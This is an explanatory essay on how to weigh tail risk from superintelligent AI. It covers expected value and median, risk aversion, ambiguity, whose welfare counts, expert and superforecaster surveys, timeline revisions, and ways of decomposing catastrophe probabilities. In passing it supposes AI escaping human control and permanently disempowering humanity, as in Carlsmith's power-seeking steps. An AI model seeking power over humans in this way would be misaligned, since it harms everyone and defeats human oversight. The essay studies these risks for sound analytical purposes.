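# Weighing tail risk from superintelligent AI: uncertain impact, attitudes to risk and the conclusions they lead to

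## What is tail risk in a forecast, and what can people disagree about?

Tail risk is the danger from improbable, extreme outcomes. The "tail" is the thin end of a range of possible outcomes, far from the usual ones. In debates about artificial intelligence, the phrase mostly refers to the worry that building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might end in human extinction or something comparably final. The range also has a good tail, in which the same technology cures most diseases or makes nearly everyone rich. Anyone asking whether such a system is worth building has to put some weight on both ends, and much of the argument is about how much weight each should get.

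Definitions of superintelligence differ in their details. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, leaves out tasks at which humans already perform almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and includes a considerable ability to act in the physical world. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as going far beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches human performance at all tasks.

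The idea is decades old, but public alarm about it is recent. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (reproduced in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. By autumn 2026 economists were writing columns on the subject, including the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026).

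An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from two outcomes that leave survivors, which are an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might live comfortably, but they would have lost for good any real influence over civilisation's future. A disaster that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild and still govern themselves.

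People often state their own probability of such an outcome as a "p(doom)". Two people who both say 10% may mean different things, because people count different events as "doom" and, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for calculating the number. Some people also think catastrophe is too likely to count as a tail risk. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, for example, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% (Irving, 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*).

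### A thousand possible futures

A full forecast is a distribution, which lists the possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose somebody imagines 1,000 equally likely futures with superintelligence and scores each, in arbitrary units, by how much better or worse it is than carrying on without superintelligence. In 900 of them the world gains 1 point, in 90 it gains 20, and in 10 it loses 500. A second forecaster agrees about everything except the number of catastrophes, which they put at 4 instead of 10.

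| Kind of future | Score | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | +1 | 900 futures, total +900 | 906 futures, total +906 |
| Large gain | +20 | 90 futures, total +1,800 | 90 futures, total +1,800 |
| Catastrophe | −500 | 10 futures, total −5,000 | 4 futures, total −2,000 |
| Sum | | −2,300 | +706 |
| Mean | | −2.3 | about +0.7 |
| Median | | +1 | +1 |

The median is the middle score when the futures are ordered from worst to best. It is +1 for both forecasters, because modest gains fill the middle of each ordering. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by 1,000. It is also the expected value of building superintelligence, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By that measure, the first forecaster should oppose the project and the second should support it, although their forecasts differ by 0.6 percentage points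 on the probability of an event that both consider very unlikely.

The mean changes sign somewhere between five and six catastrophes in 1,000. Nobody can tell those two rates apart for an event that has never happened.

The good tail has a similar effect on the mean. Large gains occur in only 9% of the first forecaster's futures but account for two-thirds of all the points gained. If those 90 futures brought modest gains instead, just four catastrophes would lower the mean to −1.0.

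How much extremes can matter depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. Adult height has thin tails. Nobody is three times as tall as the mean, and adding one more person to a group barely changes its mean height. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls so slowly that extremes can dominate the mean. A single billionaire can raise a town's mean wealth while the median resident is no richer. The example above allows only three scores, so it leaves open how much worse than −500 a future could be.

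Arguments about AI frequently use expected values, often without calling them that. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure is an average over a 999 in 1,000 chance that the effort changes nothing and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it saves everyone. Gowers is very unsure how likely extinction is, but the calculation depends only on the size of the reduction, which may be just as hard to know.

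### Curved utility

An average taken over money treats a person's second million as worth as much as the first. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in 1738 with the example of a lottery ticket, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its article on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it is worth 10,000 on average. A rich man can sensibly buy it but a pauper can't, because each extra ducat matters less to a person the more ducats they already have.

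Expected utility accounts for this. It is the same weighted average, but of how good each outcome is for the person concerned rather than of its raw size. Economists call this goodness utility.

*Imputing Risk Tolerance from Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2007) analyses thousands of people's answers to a modern version of Bernoulli's question, asked in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people. Respondents imagine having a job that guarantees their family's present income for life. A new job, equally good in other ways, has a 50-50 chance of doubling that income and a 50-50 chance of cutting it by a third. For a family on $60,000, the new job would pay either $120,000 or $40,000. The average is $80,000, so the family should accept if only expected value matters.

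Now score the outcomes by how much they matter. Put the present income at 0 and the doubled income at +10. If every dollar counted equally, the fall to $40,000 would score about −3.3. Suppose that this family would lose its house, and that the fall scores −14. The average of +10 and −14 is −2, and the family should stay put. For another family with more savings the fall might score −8, which makes the average +1, and they should take the job. In general a person should accept when

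½ U(2W) + ½ U((1 − π)W) ≥ U(W)

where W is present income, π is the fraction at risk and U is utility. On a graph, utility climbs steeply at low incomes and flattens at high ones. The more sharply the line bends, the smaller the possible cut has to be before the person will accept the gamble. This is risk aversion, the preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average.

In 1992, almost two-thirds of respondents were so cautious that they would not risk an income cut of even one-fifth, although that gamble would raise their income by 40% on average. Almost half of the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994 moved to a different category of caution. Some of the reluctance may have come from attachment to the existing job. When interviewers asked about a choice between two new jobs in 1998, the most cautious group shrank to 57%, though the difference disappeared in the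 next two rounds. So researchers can measure a person's attitude to risk only roughly, even over income, where everybody understands the stakes.

A scale of how good things are can include an attitude to gambling because its numbers can be derived from choices among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the conditions in a companion article on rivals to the theory. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and must rank them without going in circles. If one prospect ranks between two others, there must be some odds at which a gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as attractive as the middle one. And a preference between two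 gambles must not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. A theorist can therefore work backwards from the person's choices to their utilities, and the resulting curve already includes whatever makes the person cautious.

The other common argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. This argument is weaker for a decision that might cause extinction, because there may be no long run over which the results could average out.

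### Four sources of disagreement

Expected utility theory has three parts: probabilities, utilities, and a rule for combining them. Deciding on behalf of a whole society also requires choosing whose utility to include. People assessing the same technology can disagree about any of these.

The most familiar disagreement is about probabilities, as with the two forecasters above. Nielsen traces much of it to sincere differences in assumptions and to how readily people draw conclusions from simplified models when direct evidence is missing. Some people decline to settle on a number. They face ambiguity, meaning that they are uncertain about the probabilities as well as the outcome.

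Daniel Ellsberg's urn, another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When people can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, most choose red over black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both answers, because the first bet makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 and the second only if there are more. People apparently prefer known odds, and very few are available for superintelligence. If someone will say only that catastrophes number between 4 and 10 in 1,000, the mean of their forecast could be anywhere from −2.3 to +0.7, and they need a further rule to reach a decision.

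Two people can also agree on every probability but differ over how good or bad the outcomes are. If each of the ten catastrophes is scored at −200, the mean is +0.7, about the same as with four catastrophes at −500. People could well disagree in this way about permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats it as an existential catastrophe but accepts that one could question this.

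People who rank outcomes in the same order can still disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella scores 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home does better, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, two people may both prefer abundance to the status quo and the status quo to extinction, yet want opposite things because they see the gaps between those outcomes differently.

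People can also disagree about whose welfare counts. Gowers's eight million includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. A person-affecting view leaves out those later lives, because it counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. Suppose that 100 of the 500 points lost in a catastrophe are losses to the living and 400 stand for lives that never begin, and that all the gains go to the living. With ten catastrophes, the mean is −2.3 if everybody counts and +1.7 if the lives that never begin are left out. Some views also count beings other than humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a version of Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk that concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Carlsmith notes that the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of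 moral agents that humanity creates. Someone who counts AI systems may see less of a loss in a future that belongs to them, provided that their lives have value.

People can also disagree about how to treat risk itself, which is easy to confuse with curved utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but won't give up a guaranteed cup without the prospect of a very large gain. Both choose one cup over a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to give them the same kind of curved utility function, even though the second drinker values both cups equally. Someone like the second drinker could accept all of the second forecaster's figures, including the mean of +0.7, and still refuse to go ahead because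 they think the worst futures deserve more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Expected utility theory rules this out if the scores are already utilities, but some rival theories allow it.

In everyday speech, "risk tolerance" covers all four. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, the economist Charles Jones says that entrepreneurs who are "very tolerant of risk" may accept gambles with AI that the average person would not. Jones's model represents this tolerance by the curvature of utility. But an entrepreneur who accepts a risk that a neighbour would refuse may instead think catastrophe less likely, mind the loss of human control less, give no weight to people not yet born, or enjoy a gamble. Jones also suggests that poor countries may accept more AI risk than rich ones because extra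 income is worth more to them. That could happen without any difference in temperament.

The choice alone doesn't show which of these explains it, and each calls for a different reply. New evidence about how AI systems fail might persuade someone who doubts the odds, but it would do little to persuade someone who accepts the odds and doesn't count future generations. Kimball and colleagues could interpret refusals as evidence about the utility curve because the interviewers had fixed the odds, the payoffs and who would be affected, whereas people dispute all three in the case of superintelligence.

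## How widely do forecasts of AI's effects on society differ?

Published forecasts of AI's economic benefits range from under 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to an economy growing by 30% a year. Forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from about one in a million to more than one in three. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from forecasters answering different questions.

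### Economic growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

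Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or even days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate 47.4% and the rapid 14.0%. The rapid scenario is the survey's closest to superintelligence, which could be much more capable.

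Participants then forecast US economic growth, first based on everything they believed and then assuming rapid AI progress. Every group's median forecast for the years to 2030 was about 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The groups' forecasts for the late 2040s differed more.

| Group | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
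| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, an extra percentage point of growth a year would make the United States economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their ordinary forecast. They expect that in this scenario 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, down from 62%, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in the 1930s. These changes are large, but all have some historical parallel.

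The last column of the table is based on two growth rates from each participant, one with only a 10% chance of being too high and another with only a 10% chance of being too low. It shows the median of each, so the range reflects how unsure a typical forecaster is, not how much forecasters disagree. When Karger and colleagues instead pooled the economists' whole distributions, the 90th percentile rose from 7.0% to 8.4%. They had also capped the pooled forecasts at 10% to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, and some AI experts had forecast growth well above that. The cap is sensible for measuring ordinary disagreement, but it cuts off part of the good tail, where growth is very high.

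Some growth models give substantial weight to very fast growth. Tom Davidson discussed growth of around 30% a year in 2021. In Anton Korinek's 2024 model of an economy with human-level AI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave "explosive" growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can broadly replace human labour. The shared idea is that AI does both the production and the research, so extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce still more output and better technology. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 20 years at 3.5%, and is about 700 times as large after 25 years.

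At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

No group in the survey forecast growth near 30%, even when told to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Others noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

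The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, since those who expect very capable systems also expect large effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. About 84% came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability, and just 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI would be. A second panel, questioned in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress more likely than the first had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

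The result is informative about economists, but it probably understates how much beliefs about AI matter in the wider debate. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability, so it covers both people who expect AI to slightly outperform human workers and people who expect it to far outperform them. Any difference between their growth forecasts then looks like a disagreement about economics, when it may reflect different expectations about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because participants' written reasons described broadly similar technology. They also acknowledge that the survey, which 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed, may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, and that the historical data shown on the screen may have pulled answers towards the past.

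### The chance of catastrophe

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

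If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the probability of this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, again if progress is rapid, is 15% by 2100.

None of these numbers is a p(doom), because humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, and permanent disempowerment need not involve one. Small changes in the definition can also change the answer greatly. When the same panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert's answer was 62%, the median superforecaster's 70% and the public's 35%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, sets its threshold between these two definitions. Its participants gave 18 out of 24 kinds of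 AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, counting a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable intangible harm to civilisation as catastrophic. They were mostly judging a less extreme event than the one behind LEAP's headline figures, so their higher figures don't necessarily mean that they were far gloomier than LEAP's experts.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and lesser catastrophes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert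 gave 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

Those medians leave out most of the disagreement. Among the tournament's superforecasters and experts, the 5th percentile of forecasts for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero. Plausible estimates of the size of the benefits vary less than this.

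AI researchers give higher figures than superforecasters do. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. For one question, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. They gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Other questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one version specifically through a failure to control AI. Depending on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and the mean ranged from 14% to 19%.

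People who work on preventing such disasters are even more worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. They have probably thought about the question for longer than most people. But people tend to enter the field because they already consider the danger large, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

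In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures, and that a percentage makes a personal belief sound like a measurement. She is right that there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate. But the same objection applies to low estimates such as 0.38%, and someone deciding whether to build the technology still has to judge whether the risk is large enough to matter.

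Forecasts also depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number. Few people have a settled belief that either format could record. Specialists are more used to small probabilities, but the format probably affects their answers too.

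### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of extinction as 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.4%. If the most pessimistic researcher lowers their estimate to 20%, the mean drops to 7.4% and the median stays at 5%. Estimates can't go below 0%, so when the typical estimate is low, outliers can be much further above it than below it.

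Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researcher survey, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that the median estimate had not changed or that the mean had fallen by about a third.

The mean and the median suit different purposes. Someone who considers all ten researchers equally likely to be right should use the mean. The one-in-ten chance that the gloomiest is correct adds six percentage points to it, and ignoring that chance would be a mistake if the stakes are high. The median better describes the typical researcher, and a careless or exaggerated answer can't move it far. In the 2022 tournament, median forecasts were much more accurate than the individual forecasts they combined. This result supports combining forecasts, but it comes from short-run questions and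 is weak evidence about how to combine guesses about extinction.

### How good is the forecasters' record?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Several concerned benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. These included MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

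| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Later forecasts erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% that September. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major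 open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

The superforecasters were the most sceptical about both AI progress and catastrophe. They were wrong about progress, but the tournament offers little evidence that they are also wrong about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because experts were sometimes too optimistic about technology. For example, renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

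A benchmark result also bears on only one step of the argument. A forecaster can be badly wrong about how soon AI will win mathematics medals and still be right that such a system would not kill anyone. Economists have some evidence for this point. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none, despite the surprises in capability. But eighteen months is a short time in which to test predictions of a slow effect.

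A few years without a catastrophe won't settle the disagreement either. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.01%. If none happens by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.01, because the first gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 99.99%. A catastrophe would favour the first by a factor of 100, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

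### How fast forecasts change

Beliefs about the pace of AI have been far less stable than beliefs about growth. In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

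The same panel judged AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale of past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is on a par with the rise of humans. Most of the experts (57.5%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Even so, they mostly put the chance of mass death at several per cent if progress is fast.

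Questions about what panellists will agree on are easy to misread. LEAP asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world in December 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which LEAP's first report, in November 2025, wrongly described as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. An expert could give that answer while being almost certain that the majority would not choose the rapid scenario, just as a pollster can expect a candidate to get 23% of the vote and have almost no chance of winning. The institute corrected the report within the month, after critics pointed out the error. The economists' 14% for rapid progress is a probability, although it too concerns how a panel of experts would judge AI in 2030.

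The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change.

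Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected this soonest had given it even odds of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

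Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027 and that AI was already speeding up research.

The new dates are tentative. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their dates also depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Still, Lifland's group now forecasts AI better than top experts more than 20 years earlier than the LEAP median for AGI, which is in most respects easier to achieve. LEAP's experts answered before the November evidence appeared, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

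Such a revision changes a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe even if they have learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. LEAP's median estimates of that risk for 2100 are 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. If we leave out the moderate case, someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, as the economists did, should put the overall risk at about 3%. If they decide after the November news that rapid progress has a 50% chance, their estimate should rise to 6%.

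## Why is the overall impact so hard to estimate?

Even someone who knew exactly when superintelligence would arrive would still have to estimate how likely it is to escape human control, how much good it would do if it didn't, and how people would behave in the meantime.

### The choice of comparison

Most risk estimates start by counting how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change its estimate by about 20%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that extinction from AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved building something more intelligent than its makers.

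Different historical comparisons also lead to very different estimates of the risk. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* compares AI with earlier scientific and industrial revolutions, all of which ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence. By that comparison, the risk is close to zero. A reader of the essay replied that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them. The causes of those extinctions are disputed, but a forecaster who starts from this case will have a much higher initial estimate.

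Even if people agreed on a reference class, the risk would still be hard to estimate. Suppose there have been 20 technologies as important as electricity, and none has caused human extinction. If each had carried a 5% risk, humanity would still have had a 36% chance of surviving all 20, so the record is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. The record is also a biased sample, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived.

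Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. *AI is not normal technology* criticises them for inferring from gradual effects that AI will be continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair. The history of technology is better evidence about how quickly businesses adopt new tools than about extinction.

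### Several uncertain steps

Without a precedent, forecasters can break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates, as Carlsmith does in his report on power-seeking AI. But uncertainty about the steps makes the mean of the product very different from its median.

Suppose a path has four steps, all of which must happen, and a forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. There are then 16 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

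| Steps with probability 0.9 | Combinations | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% | 4.9% |
| Three | 4 | 7.29% | 29.2% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% | 65.6% |

The median is 0.81% and the mean is 6.25%. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the single combination in which all four steps are likely. "The risk is probably below 1%" and "the risk is about 6%" are both accurate descriptions of these beliefs.

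The example also depends heavily on treating the four steps as independent. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control a system much smarter than people, makes all four steps likely or all four unlikely. The forecaster is exactly as unsure about each step as before, but the mean is now 32.8%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, applied the idea to survey answers. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Respondents assumed that AGI would be invented and gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, including that safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones and that an unsafe system would gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%, while the respondents'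 direct estimates of that risk averaged 23.2%.

Froolow then used a computer to pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply them together, repeating this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The simple mean was 9.65%.

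The essay's headline figure, however, was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. Froolow calculated it by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. Very low estimates reduce this average much more than they reduce a simple mean. In the four-step example, it would be about 0.9% instead of 6.25%.

Critics said that the geometric mean of the odds was the wrong average to act on, and one of them gave an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely. A player wins $80 if both coins land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds puts the chance at about 9%, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet. Froolow answered that no single average can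 replace the full distribution, which is true, but calculating an expected value still requires the simple mean of the probabilities.

Another objection was that the method mixes different people's answers. If an optimist gives all six steps 10% and a pessimist gives them all 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers step by step produces an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every mixture includes some of the optimist's low numbers. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%. Critics added that a list of steps that must all happen covers only one route to disaster, and that a model with several independent routes would give a higher figure.

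So the 1.6% doesn't hold up, but the lopsided distribution might, and it has a practical use. Froolow compares the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the average risk of fire is 10% a year. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses, the risk in any given house may be either 1% or 50%. Precautions suited to a 10% risk would be wrong in both cases, so the buyer should first find out who did the wiring.

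### Mistakes in the argument itself

The simulations above treat the list of steps as correct and vary only the numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens if the reasoning is wrong. Imagine a scientific report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is

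P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a reader thinks that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that if there is one, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change it.

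A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in an argument is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A sound argument needs an adequate background theory, a model that applies the theory properly and correct calculations. Calculation errors alone are common. Even in hospitals, where errors can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

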